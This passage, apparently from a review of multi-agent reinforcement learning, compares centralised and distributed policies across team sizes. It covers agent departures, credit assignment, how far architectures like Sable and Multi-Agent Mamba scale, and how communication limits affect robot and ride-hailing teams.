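A distributed policy is easy to extend to a larger team because the designer can give each new agent a copy. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) took one of the four policies from a trained four-agent team and gave it to every agent in teams of three, four and five. The copies earned 7.07% less reward than individually trained policies in the four-agent team and 3.60% less in the five-agent team, so giving every agent the same policy seems to have reduced reward more than changing the team size did.

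In *PC3D*, Akman and Kucharski (2026) trained distributed policies on several team sizes, adding sizes in stages, and tested them on larger teams. In Spread, for example, they trained with 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 agents and tested with 9 and 10. They kept each observation the same length by showing an agent only its three nearest landmarks and teammates. They also used RWARE and level-based foraging (LBF), a grid game in which agents must combine their levels to collect food.

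Their method, PC3D, uses a centralised "teacher" during training. The teacher applies attention to all the agents' observations to produce a few summary vectors, then combines these into a personal summary for each agent. Each agent learns to predict its own summary from its own history. These are the average returns on the unseen team sizes, with the LBF scores multiplied by 100:

| Method | Critic | Spread, 9–10 agents | LBF, 7–8 agents | RWARE, 9–10 agents |
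|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | Local information only | −103.43 | 8.24 | 6.17 |
| MAPPO | Centralised, with padding up to the largest team | −86.13 | 7.91 | 2.77 |
| PIC-MAPPO | Centralised and permutation invariant | −84.42 | 8.40 | 5.67 |
| PC3D | Centralised and permutation invariant, with the teacher | −79.18 | 8.98 | 7.73 |

In all three tasks, PC3D did best and the padded critic did worse than the permutation-invariant one. The RWARE results are noisy, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 3.0 over five runs. All four methods trained on the same staged mixture, so the table does not measure how much the mixture helped.

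Akman and Kucharski note that PC3D is least useful when agents can communicate. A centralised controller could then use the teacher's summaries directly, so the agents would not need to predict them.

*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network, to give each agent its own behaviour. The paper reports that the method's performance stayed stable on all tasks at team sizes inside and outside the training range, while the compared methods stagnated or got worse.

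### Centralised policies on much larger teams

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on centralised policies. It tests autoregressive policies built on Sable, a relative of MAT, on teams up to four times as large as any in training. The policies learned offline, from recorded episodes, and were not trained on the test tasks.

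Besides LBF and RWARE, the study used SMAX and Connector. SMAX is a simplified version of the StarCraft battles. In Connector, agents draw lines across a grid to their targets without blocking one another. The study used 28 training tasks and 34 test tasks in total.

Hidaoui and colleagues compared three training objectives on the same network. BC-Sable imitates the recorded actions. CQL-Sable learns action values but keeps them low for actions that are missing from the data. Oryx also learns values and uses them to favour the better recorded actions.

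Each training batch contained equal shares of all the training tasks and mixed team sizes, with the smaller teams padded and masked. The agents' positions were shuffled at every update so that the network could not tie a role to a position.

A score of 1 in the following table equals the best return of a Sable model trained online on the test task. The fourth column gives the average gain over models trained on a single task.

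| Testbed | Team sizes in training | Team sizes in testing | Gain from several tasks | Oryx | CQL-Sable | BC-Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 2, 4, 8 | 16, 32 | 5.4 times | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Connector | 3–7, 10–13 | 18–45 | 2.9 times | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| SMAX | 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 13 | 3.2 times | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| LBF | 2–5 | 3, 4, 6, 8 | 1.3 times | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

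RWARE and Connector test generalisation to larger teams most directly, because every test team was larger than every training team. In Connector, Oryx trained with at most 13 agents and achieved 85% of the online model's return with 18 to 45. In RWARE, the best method achieved 62% with 16 or 32 robots. This version of RWARE ends the episode at the first collision, so crowding is especially harmful.

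Some of the behaviour on large teams was sensible. In a medium-sized warehouse with two robots, a trained model sent them quickly through the aisles to look for requested shelves. With 32 robots, a team size not used in training, the same model sent robots that had finished their work to a corner, out of the others' way.

Adding more data from the same tasks did not have the same effect as adding more tasks. When Hidaoui and colleagues increased the number of recorded steps in RWARE, scores on the training tasks improved but scores on the test tasks levelled off. Increasing the network size from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters improved both. Omitting the masks and the shuffling lowered RWARE test scores by about 16%, and drawing each batch from a single task lowered them by 37%.

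The study does not isolate the effect of team size, because the tasks also differ in other ways. Connector's grids grow with its teams, and SMAX changes the number of enemies. In RWARE, seven of the twelve test tasks use a warehouse layout from training and change only the number of robots, while the other five also have a new layout. Separate scores for these two groups would have shown how much of the loss came from team size. The study also includes no distributed policies, so it cannot show whether centralised ones transfer better.

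Hidaoui and colleagues support their results with a bound on the regret, the return that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the test task:

regret ≤ ε + 2L × (distance to the nearest training task).

Here ε is the largest regret on any training task, and L limits how fast a policy's return can change from one task to another. Adding varied tasks shortens the distance, and a larger network can reduce ε.

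The bound is of little use when the team size changes, at least with the distance that Hidaoui and colleagues suggest. That distance compares tasks partly by their starting situations, after padding them to the same format. An episode with 8 robots and 24 empty slots never starts in the same situation as one with 32 robots, so the two tasks count as completely different and the bound allows the largest possible loss. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothness assumption may fail when tasks differ abruptly. In their experiments, they instead measure distance by simple descriptions of the tasks, such as the numbers of robots and shelves.

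### Compressing the team into one vector

Another approach separates encoding the team's observations from choosing actions. *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (Jayalath, Morad and Prorok, 2024) uses a set autoencoder, whose encoder compresses any number of observations into one fixed-length vector and whose decoder tries to reconstruct the whole set from that vector. The autoencoder is trained only to make the reconstruction match the original, so its training needs no reward.

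They then freeze the encoder and train a policy that takes the vector and the agent's own observation as inputs. The agent's own observation is necessary because the vector is permutation invariant, so it doesn't identify the agent the policy is choosing an action for. In their experiments every agent could communicate with every other, so the policy was centralised.

The test task was Discovery, in which two agents must be close to a target at the same time to score. The encoder was trained on teams of one, two and three agents. In teams of four and five, policies that used it did significantly better than policies without communication. With ten agents they still did better, but by a smaller margin.

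In this experiment, only the encoder had to handle an unseen team size. Jayalath and colleagues trained new policies for the larger teams, so the policies could adapt to any distortion in the vector. Training a policy with three agents and then using it with ten would be a harder test.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error also serves as a warning that a situation is new. Jayalath and colleagues set a threshold at the mean error from pre-training plus three standard deviations, and the errors for teams of four and five agents exceeded it. They prove that, for a sufficiently smooth value function, the loss in value is at most proportional to the reconstruction error. The policies for four and five agents still worked well, so a high error does not necessarily mean that the policy will fail.

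### When agents leave during an episode

A centralised policy can react to the loss of a robot at the next step, because the robot's observation drops out of the joint observation. A network that accepts any number of agents can then process one fewer observation, but a network with fixed slots needs a placeholder. In most implementations the placeholder is an absorbing state, a special observation that the agent keeps until the episode ends, whatever action it selects.

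In most SMAC battles, the team shrinks as units die. SMAC gives dead units an observation of all zeros, according to *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021).

A mask keeps these zeros out of the team mean, as it does with padding, but it also removes information about how many robots are left. One solution is to give each working robot an extra feature equal to 1 and average it over all the slots. If one of three robots breaks down, the result is 2/3, the share of robots still working.

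Cohen and colleagues argue that absorbing states slow down learning. They trained two networks to compute the mean of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75. A fully connected network received the numbers and a zero for each empty slot, in shuffled order, while a self-attention network received only the numbers. The fully connected network needed more training as the maximum number of empty slots increased, and the attention network clearly outperformed it. The task suits attention particularly well, since equal attention weights produce a mean.

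Saleh Abadi and colleagues criticise padding because it caps the size of the team. In their firefighting simulation, agents leave when they run out of suppressant, and fires start and go out. PLATO's policy scores each current fire against a summary of the team, so the number of actions always matches the number of fires. Each agent acts on its own local view, so the policy is distributed.

### Credit after an agent has gone

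An agent's last action can earn the team a reward after the agent has left. Cohen and colleagues call learning from such rewards the posthumous credit assignment problem. In their game Dungeon Escape, one agent must sacrifice itself to kill a dragon that holds a key. The others use the key to escape. If the agent's training data end with its death, it never receives the reward for the escape.

Absorbing states solve this by keeping the dead agent in the data until the end. Cohen and colleagues' method, MA-POCA, solves it with a centralised critic that applies self-attention to the active agents only. In a simplified one-step form, the target for the dying agent's last action is

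r + γ V(observations of the remaining agents).

Suppose the sacrifice earns no reward, the critic's value estimate for the remaining team is 0.9, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, even though the agent is gone before the team escapes. The critic can also handle new agents, because the number of observations can increase or decrease between steps.

To separate the agents' contributions, MA-POCA trains a second network, much like COMA's baseline. For each agent, this network estimates the return from the other agents' observations and actions and the agent's own observation, but not its action. The agent's advantage is the return minus this estimate.

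Cohen and colleagues compared MA-POCA with a version of COMA that uses absorbing states and with PPO, in which each agent learns alone. They ran each method with ten random seeds on four tasks. In the two tasks with a constant team, MA-POCA learned slightly faster than COMA. In Dungeon Escape and Baton Pass, a relay in which agents create their successors, it learned much faster and its results varied less between runs.

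COMA also eventually found the optimal policy in these tasks, so the absorbing states slowed training but did not reduce final performance. PPO's agents gradually learned to avoid the dragon, and they escaped the dungeon only about half the time, when one of them ran into the dragon by accident.

MA-POCA centralises only the critic and the baseline, which it uses for training, while each actor uses its own observation. The same critic could in principle train a centralised actor such as a GLPE network, but Cohen and colleagues did not try this. They consider joint policies impractical because such policies assume perfect communication.

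### Separating bad luck from bad decisions

When an agent leaves for reasons beyond the team's control, the remaining agents can be blamed for the loss. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) explains that credit assignment methods assume a fixed team, and that permanent departures break this assumption. Temporary absences leave gaps in an agent's history.

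Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose comparing an action only with other actions under the same event. For example, suppose a fast robot may be replaced by a slow one, with probability 1/2. Its partner can stay where it is or move to cover part of the fast robot's area, and at first does each half the time. The team's expected returns are:

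| Partner's action | No replacement | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 2 |
| Cover | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 9 | 4 |

The overall average is 6.5. If the partner covers and the replacement happens, the team earns 6, so the ordinary advantage is 6 − 6.5 = −0.5 and training discourages the better action. Thakur and Singhal's method instead subtracts 4, the average when the replacement happens, which gives the action an advantage of +2.

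Over many episodes, the advantage of covering averages 0.5 under both calculations. This agrees with the proof that the method leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. But the method can reduce the noise from events that the agents didn't cause.

In a diagnostic task, their method earned an average return of 341.4, compared with 319.4 for both MAPPO and a version of MAPPO whose critic received information about the events. In a version of Spread where agents are replaced during the episode, a variant that gives less weight to the interaction between actions and events had the best average return at high replacement rates. The number of agents stays constant in this task, and the policies are distributed, with a centralised critic used only during training.

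The method assumes that, given the history, the agents' current actions don't affect who leaves. This holds for random breakdowns but not in Dungeon Escape, where an agent leaves because it attacks the dragon. Subtracting the average value after that departure could remove the credit the agent needs to learn to sacrifice itself.

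## How many agents can one centralised policy control?

A network that accepts any number of agents may still not work for a team of a thousand. It may take too long to choose a joint action, run out of memory during training, or fail to learn even when the hardware is fast enough and has enough memory. Researchers have reduced the time and memory problems enough to train one network on 1,024 agents, but learning remains difficult.

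### The cost of one decision

If each layer uses 64 numbers per agent, a GLPE layer needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 multiplications per agent for the agent's own term, plus 4,096 for the team term, which is computed once for the whole team. An attention layer needs 12,288 multiplications per agent to compute the queries, keys and values, plus 128 for every ordered pair of agents, half for the score and half for the weighted sum. An autoregressive policy such as MAT also has to choose the actions one at a time.

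| | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in one GLPE layer | 45,000 | 414,000 | 4.1 million |
| Multiplications in one attention layer | 136,000 | 2.5 million | 140 million |
| Sequential decoding steps, if autoregressive | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

With ten agents, computation over pairs of agents makes up less than a tenth of the attention layer's total. That share reaches half at 96 agents and 91% at 1,000.

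A modern graphics processor performs trillions of multiplications per second, so 140 million take very little time if they run in parallel. But the decoding steps must run one after another, so extra processors don't help. If each step takes a millisecond, a team of 1,000 agents waits a second for every joint action.

Memory is the tighter limit in training. A standard attention layer stores all its scores until it has computed the gradient. With 1,000 agents, a batch of 1,000 time steps produces a billion scores per layer, which take up 4 GB at four bytes each. With ten agents, the scores for the same number of time steps take up 0.4 MB.

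A policy that uses past observations can need much more computation. A GRU's memory has a fixed size, so the computation per step doesn't rise during an episode. With attention over the whole history, the policy must score each new observation against every earlier one. After 500 steps, the length of an RWARE episode, a policy controlling ten robots has stored 5,000 observations and must compute 50,000 scores per layer for the next decision. With a thousand robots, it would have to compute 500 million. MAT avoids this computation by using only current observations.

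### How Sable makes the cost linear

Sable keeps MAT's encoder and decoder but replaces attention with retention, a mechanism from language modelling. Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Performant, Memory Efficient and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to teams of agents. Retention drops the softmax function and uses the product of query and key directly as the weight. The sum can then be rearranged:

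outputᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ = qᵢ S, where S = Σⱼ kⱼᵀ vⱼ.

Here qᵢ is agent i's query, and kⱼ and vⱼ are agent j's key and value. S is a 64 × 64 matrix shared by all agents. The network adds each agent's contribution to S once, and each agent then reads S once, so the work is proportional to n. Softmax attention can't use this shortcut because it exponentiates each pair's score before summing.

The robots in the earlier attention example observe 1, 3 and 5 and have keys −2, 0 and 2, values 1, 3 and 5, and queries −1, 0 and 1. S is −2 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 8, and multiplying it by each query gives the outputs −8, 0 and 8. Computing every pair separately gives the same result. These outputs are no longer weighted averages, so the network normalises them afterwards.

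By the same count as before, a retention layer for 1,000 agents takes about 20 million multiplications, compared with 140 million for attention. For ten agents it takes 205,000, more than attention does. At this width, retention takes fewer multiplications only when there are more than 64 agents.

To remember the past, Sable carries S from one time step to the next and shrinks it by a factor κ between 0 and 1. This is the recurrent form, which the encoder uses when the team acts:

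Sₜ = κ Sₜ₋₁ + Σⱼ kⱼᵀ vⱼ,

where the sum covers all agents' observations at time t. With κ = 0.9, an observation from ten steps ago counts 35% as much as a new one. All observations from the same step shrink together, so an agent's place in the list doesn't affect how quickly the network forgets what it saw. At the end of an episode, Sable resets S to zero.

S has 4,096 entries at both step 1 and step 500, so the amount of computation per decision stays the same at every step. However, these entries have to summarise everything the team has seen, whereas attention keeps every observation separately.

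The decoder uses the same idea for actions. After each agent chooses an action, the decoder adds that action's contribution to a second table, which the next agent reads. The thousandth agent's step therefore takes no more computation than the second's, but a team of 1,000 agents still needs 1,000 steps in sequence.

### Training in chunks

Working through stored experience one observation at a time would waste the hardware's ability to run calculations in parallel, so Sable switches to a chunkwise form for training. It splits the stored sequence into chunks, computes all pairs within a chunk at once, and passes S from each chunk to the next:

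output of a chunk = (QKᵀ ⊙ D) V + (Q S_prev) ⊙ ξ.

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of the whole chunk, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each entry of D is a decay factor, equal to κ raised to the number of steps between two observations, or 0 if the second comes later or belongs to another episode. S_prev is the table from the previous chunk, and ξ shrinks it according to how long ago that chunk ended. The results match the recurrent form because both add up the same terms.

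For ten robots and 128 time steps, the sequence has 1,280 observations. Processing it as a single chunk would require 1.6 million scores, while eight chunks of 16 steps require 205,000. With the chunk length fixed, doubling the number of steps doubles the number of chunks, so the number of scores grows linearly with the number of steps. On RWARE, Mahjoub and colleagues used chunks as short as one-sixteenth of the stored sequence, which saved memory without hurting performance.

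This works less well for very large teams, because all observations from one time step must normally stay in the same chunk. With 1,024 agents, a single step needs over a million scores. In their tests on large teams, Mahjoub and colleagues instead trained on single time steps, as MAT does, and split the agents into chunks of 32.

As a result, each chunk in the encoder receives a summary of the chunks before it but nothing from those after it, so the first 32 agents act without the observations of the other 992. On average, an agent's action can depend on the observations of about half the team, so the policy is only partly centralised. Retention doesn't strictly require this, because the network could first sum S over all the chunks and then give every agent the total, with computation still linear in the number of agents.

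### How well Sable performs

Mahjoub and colleagues tested Sable on 45 tasks with 2 to 27 agents. They tuned every method on every task and trained it ten times for 20 million steps. Sable did significantly better than all the other methods on 34 tasks. These are the average returns on some of the tasks with larger teams, along with the smaller versions of Connector:

| Task | Agents | Sable | MAT | MAPPO | IPPO |
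|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Connector | 5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Connector | 10 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Connector | 23 | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| RWARE, large map | 8 | 9.06 | 11.26 | 5.84 | 3.18 |
| Spread | 10 | −38.8 | −57.2 | −42.3 | −42.5 |
| SMACv2 | 20 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 0.89 |
| SMAX, 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 1.99 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.83 |

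In Connector, Sable's lead over the better distributed method grows from 0.02 with three agents to 0.43 with 23. The joint observation alone can't explain Sable's success, because MAT also receives it and does worse than both distributed methods at every team size.

Mahjoub and colleagues attribute Sable's advantage over MAT to retention and the ability to process long sequences. When they gave MAT the same normalisation and the same type of feed-forward layer as Sable, its performance on RWARE improved slightly but remained well below Sable's.

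Tests with larger teams used the food-collecting game LBF for up to 128 agents, beyond which the simulator became too slow. Tests with up to 1,024 agents used Neom, a simpler environment built for the purpose. With 512 agents, Sable processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as MAT. With 1,024, MAT needed more than the graphics processor's 80 GB of memory, while Sable used about as much memory as IPPO.

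Sable's returns on these large teams were consistently but only slightly higher than MAT's. The margin may have been small because Sable trained on single time steps here, without the long sequences that helped it on the smaller tasks.

### State-space blocks and sparse attention

Multi-Agent Mamba replaces MAT's attention with Mamba, a type of state-space model. Daniel, de Kock and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models*, run it along the list of agents, where it updates a fixed-size hidden state z once per agent:

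zᵢ = Āᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + B̄ᵢ xᵢ, yᵢ = Cᵢ zᵢ.

Here xᵢ is agent i's input and yᵢ its output. The network computes Āᵢ, B̄ᵢ and Cᵢ from the input, so what it keeps and discards can depend on that input. It performs one update per agent, so computation grows linearly with the number of agents.

A single forward pass through the list would give agent 1 no information about the others, so the encoder also runs through the list backwards and adds the two results. The decoder needs only a forward pass because each agent's action should depend only on the actions of agents earlier in the list. The order of the list matters more than in Sable's encoder, since information from agent 1 passes through 998 updates before it reaches the update for agent 1,000.

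Daniel and colleagues found that the time per step on SMACv2 battles grew linearly with the number of agents for Multi-Agent Mamba and MAPPO, and roughly quadratically for MAT. Their largest team was the 27 marines of 27m_vs_30m, where Multi-Agent Mamba's average return was 1.96, compared with 1.91 for MAT and 1.81 for MAPPO. Across all tasks, Multi-Agent Mamba matched MAT's final performance and needed fewer samples to learn. But on SMACv2 with ten units, the distributed MAPPO did best, with 1.77 compared with 1.64 for MAT and 1.58 for Multi-Agent Mamba.

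The Sable and Mamba studies both come from InstaDeep and use the same software library, yet MAT's return on the map 10m_vs_11m is 1.31 in one and 1.87 in the other. Training settings can evidently affect returns as much as the choice between attention and its replacements.

Another approach keeps attention but uses less of it. *BatchParScale* (Raaschou-Jensen, Kaya and Elliott, 2026) treats each agent's history as a separate stream and lets the streams attend to one another only at a few selected positions. The method was competitive on several tasks that require coordination. It reduces the compute needed for attention between agents by a constant factor, but the number of pairs of agents still grows with n².

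### Learning from stored data

Training on recorded data avoids the large amount of computation needed to simulate large teams, but any recording covers almost none of a large team's possible joint actions. With five actions each, 50 agents have about 9 × 10³⁴. A value network has to extrapolate to the rest, and an algorithm that picks the joint action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose value is overestimated.

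*Oryx* (Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2025) combines Sable's network with a training objective that avoids such guesses. It trains the value estimates only on recorded actions. It also trains the policy to imitate those actions, weighting each in proportion to exp(A/α), where A is the action's estimated advantage and α is a constant. With α = 1, an action with an advantage of +1 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with an advantage of −1. Oryx applies this objective to one agent at a time, given the recorded actions of the agents before it.

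In a small maze, two agents had to choose different colours, remember their choice and reach the matching goals without blocking each other. Oryx scored 0.99 and 0.94 out of 1 with two datasets. Without memory it scored 0.58 and 0.63, and without autoregressive action selection it scored 0.

The largest test used Connector with up to 50 agents and a million time steps sampled from Sable's training. From about 23 agents upwards, Oryx came close to Sable's final training score. MAICQ, a method with distributed policies and a mixing network, reached about 25% of that score. Formanek and colleagues did not include MAT or MAPPO in this test. MAICQ also differs from Oryx in its memory and training objective, so the gap doesn't show how much the joint observation contributed.

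### Centralising only the assignment

Some tasks allow a more drastic simplification. Suppose ten vehicles have to reach ten delivery addresses, and the vehicles never get in each other's way. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti et al., 2026) splits this problem into learning how one vehicle reaches any given address and deciding which vehicle goes where.

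Their method, SALT, trains a single-agent policy that takes the vehicle's state s and a target z as inputs. It also learns ĵ(s, z), the expected cost of getting from s to z. A central solver then finds the assignment with the lowest total cost. Suppose the costs are:

| | Address 1 | Address 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 2 | 3 |
| Vehicle B | 3 | 8 |

Vehicle A is closest to address 1, but sending it there leaves vehicle B with a cost of 8, for a total of 10. Swapping their addresses reduces the total to 6.

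Pezzetti and colleagues prove that the best team cost is never higher than the cost of the best assignment, provided ĵ is accurate. The two costs are equal if movement is deterministic. With random delays, the team can do better than a fixed assignment by switching targets when a vehicle gets stuck, so SALT can recompute the assignment at every step.

SALT centralises the assignment but not the learning. If the solver runs at every step, each agent's target, and therefore its action, depends on all the agents' states, so the policy as a whole is centralised. If the solver runs only once, at the start, the agents can act separately afterwards. An exact solver takes on the order of n³ operations, or about a billion for 1,000 agents. This grows faster than the number of operations in attention, but the network only has to process one agent and one target at a time.

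In a grid world with random movement errors, Pezzetti and colleagues increased the team from 2 to 128 agents and enlarged the grid to keep the density of targets constant. SALT, with PPO as its single-agent learner, reached targets with a 99% success rate at every team size. MAPPO did not reach 70% with eight agents after two billion interactions with the environment. On smaller teams, SALT needed up to 480 times fewer interactions to reach the same success rate.

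The exponential growth of the joint state-action space, which Pezzetti and colleagues give as the explanation for MAPPO's failure, can't be the whole reason. MAPPO chooses each agent's action separately, and it won every battle with 25 marines in the study by Wen and colleagues. A more specific difference is that MAPPO had to learn from a team reward where each agent should go, whereas SALT has the split between assignment and movement built in. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing the task's structure, but not that centralised networks learn better than distributed ones, since it includes no centralised network such as MAT or Sable.

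SALT also cut travel times on a simulated road network of southern Manhattan with 2,087 intersections. After training with 20 vehicles, it reduced them by a median of 14.8% with one vehicle and 21.3% with 100, compared with a fixed shortest-path plan. A single vehicle has no others to coordinate with, so most of the gain seems to come from better routing.

The method assumes that agents barely affect one another's movement. Pezzetti and colleagues prove that weak interactions cause only a limited loss, but their proof does not cover collisions or strong interactions. Warehouse robots that block each other's aisles would violate the assumption.

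### Why large teams are hard to train

Sharing an advantage across agents adds noise to each agent's update, and faster networks don't remove it. Formanek and colleagues cite a bound on this extra variance that is proportional to n − 1 for n agents, so the bound is 111 times as high for 1,000 agents as for ten.

Sharing one network among all agents can reduce this problem if what one agent learns applies to the others, because each time step then supplies n noisy updates, and their average is more accurate than a single update. A counterfactual baseline like COMA's, which Oryx uses, also helps by removing the factor n − 1 from the bound. SALT avoids the problem because each agent's cost depends only on its own path to its own target, so a team of 128 supplies 128 separate training examples per episode.

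The number of agents is also a poor measure of difficulty. Formanek and colleagues point out that many SMAC battles become easier as the teams grow. In Connector, difficulty depends on how crowded the grid is. MAICQ's score improved between 23 and 30 agents, probably because the 30-agent grid was slightly larger, and fell again as more agents filled that same grid.

### Has the advantage held up with hundreds of agents?

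The largest teams on which these methods were tested, and the distributed methods they faced there, are as follows:

| Method | Largest team | Environment | Distributed method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 1,024 | Neom | IPPO |
| Sable | 128 | LBF | IPPO |
| SALT | 128 | Grid world | MAPPO, which already failed with 8 agents |
| Oryx | 50 | Connector | MAICQ |
| Multi-Agent Mamba | 27 | SMAX | MAPPO |

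With 1,024 agents, Sable kept a stable return of about 25 on Neom, while IPPO started well and then got worse as training continued. But agents in Neom have little reason to share observations. Each agent has to pick the right value from a repeating pattern, and it observes its own previous actions and whether its current value is correct. It could try the values in turn until one is right, which takes at most five attempts. A good distributed policy therefore exists, but IPPO failed to learn one. Mahjoub and colleagues estimate that only 40% to 50% of Sable's agents found the right value.

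The LBF test is more relevant. Each agent sees 25 of the grid's 4,096 squares, but 128 agents together could see up to 3,200, so the joint observation could reveal most of the food. Sable did better than IPPO here too. However, tuning on such large teams was too slow, so Mahjoub and colleagues reused settings from a task with three agents. This may have hurt IPPO more than Sable. They did not test MAPPO on these teams. With settings tuned for each task, the largest team on which Sable beat both MAPPO and IPPO had 27 agents.

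## What if agents cannot always reach the controller?

A centralised policy needs every agent's observation before it can choose any agent's action. With ten warehouse robots, the controller must receive ten observations and send back ten actions within each time step. If one robot's link fails, the controller lacks that robot's observation and the robot receives no instructions. If the controller fails, the whole team stops. Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, object that centralised policies need either the global state or an instantaneous channel with enough bandwidth, and that real teams often have neither.

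Even when each link is reliable, the chance of losing at least one message grows with the number of agents. Suppose the network loses 1% of messages at random and each time step requires two messages per robot. With ten robots, all 20 messages arrive in 82% of time steps, but with 100 robots, all 200 arrive in only 13%.

The robots could do without a controller if each one broadcast its observation and ran its own copy of the policy. This removes the single point of failure, but every robot must then receive every other robot's observation. Ten robots need 90 successful deliveries per step, and all 90 succeed only 40% of the time. Robots that have received different observations may compute different joint actions and get in each other's way.

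### How much data the controller needs

The amount of data is often a smaller problem than whether it arrives reliably. In a navigation task from *MAST* (Owerko, Vatnsdal and colleagues, 2025), 100 robots each observe 14 numbers and make one decision per second. At four bytes per number, each observation takes 56 bytes, so the team sends about 45 kilobits per second. The controller returns two velocity numbers to each robot, which adds 6 kilobits. Standard internet packet headers of 28 bytes per message add another 45 kilobits, for a total of about 96 kilobits per second. An ordinary Wi-Fi network can carry hundreds of times as much, but an underwater acoustic link may be too slow.

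Camera-like observations need far more. In a second task from the same study, each robot observes a 32 × 32 image with four channels, which a small network on the robot compresses to 32 numbers. For 100 robots, the observations alone would require:

| What each robot sends | Bytes | One decision per second | Ten decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 numbers | 56 | 45 kbit/s | 448 kbit/s |
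| Full image | 16,384 | 13 Mbit/s | 131 Mbit/s |
| Image compressed to 32 numbers | 128 | 102 kbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |

In Owerko and colleagues' 100-robot system, limited radio range and the delay of relayed messages would cause problems well before limited bandwidth, which they argue prevents centralised control from scaling.

### Systems that already have a central operator

Some real systems collect all the observations in one place anyway. A ride-hailing company knows where its drivers are and which passengers are waiting, because both use its app. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ride-Hailing* (2020) describes a central planner that receives these data in real time and assigns tasks to drivers. In experiments on real data, its method did better than the matching method then in use. A lost connection is less serious in ride-hailing than in a robot team, since a driver who misses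 one offer can still drive safely.

Deep reinforcement learning is already used in this setting. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the Chinese company DiDi put such an algorithm for dispatching orders into production in 2017. *RideGym* (2026) describes a common design in which the system learns a value for each possible pairing of a vehicle and an order, then finds the best overall matching, so only the assignment is central, as in SALT. DiDi's use of deep reinforcement learning therefore doesn't imply that one large network chose every driver's action.

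*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Order-dispatching via Order-Vehicle Distribution Matching* (2019) notes that most dispatch methods were centralised and had to consider every possible match. It proposes instead that vehicles choose orders separately, and describes a hybrid system for deployment on DiDi's platform.

Matsunaga and colleagues say centralised control is generally unsuitable for systems such as traffic signals, power grids and large fleets, because of the huge joint action space and the communication overhead. The ride-hailing example is evidence against this for fleets. Traffic signals don't need much bandwidth either. If 2,000 junctions each reported 100 numbers every five seconds, they would produce about 1.3 megabits per second in total.

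Evidence from working traffic systems and warehouses is harder to find. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and Udekwe, 2025) lists communication limits and the gap between simulation and reality among the problems that still hold back deployment in transport.

### Lost, late and forged observations

A few experiments have interfered with the messages that a team depends on. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) did this with a centralised policy called POTIE. A GRU summarises each agent's history, then a Transformer encoder relates the summaries to one another and adds a correction to each. An MLP turns each corrected summary into that agent's action values, which QMIX's mixer combines during training.

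To simulate outages, Wojtala and colleagues blocked attention between pairs of agents. At every step, each link had a 10% chance of being redrawn as working or broken. At the harshest setting they recommend, 60% of links were down on average, and a typical outage lasted 25 steps. POTIE still performed well on SMAC and SMACv2, although its input didn't show which links were down. Training appears to have included outages too, so this result doesn't show how a policy trained on perfect links would react.

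The test is also milder than it sounds, because two agents with a broken link can still exchange information through a third. One attention layer passes the information to the third agent, and the next layer passes it on. In a team of ten with 60% of links down, about 85% of pairs have a direct link or a path through one other agent. A physical network would need an extra round of messages for each such layer.

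In *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) started with teams trained on perfect communication links. Each agent acted on its own current observation and on summaries that its teammates had broadcast one step earlier. The researchers then dropped 90% of the messages, which left gaps of ten steps on average.

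To fill the gaps, they added a module called Herald, which predicts each missing message from earlier messages and those that did arrive. They froze the policy and trained only Herald. In the first 240 training episodes, communication was perfect, and they deleted messages afterwards. In the next 240, the team relied on Herald's predictions. On SMAC battles with three to eight agents, the team kept 92.1% of its ideal win rate, more than with existing remedies.

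A forged message can do more harm than a lost one because it misleads its recipient. Herald compares each message with the one it predicted and with the other messages, and treats suspicious ones as lost. It remained robust when attackers altered messages, replayed old ones or chose the changes most likely to affect the recipient's action. But Hu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each kind of attack, so a designer would have to know which kind to expect.

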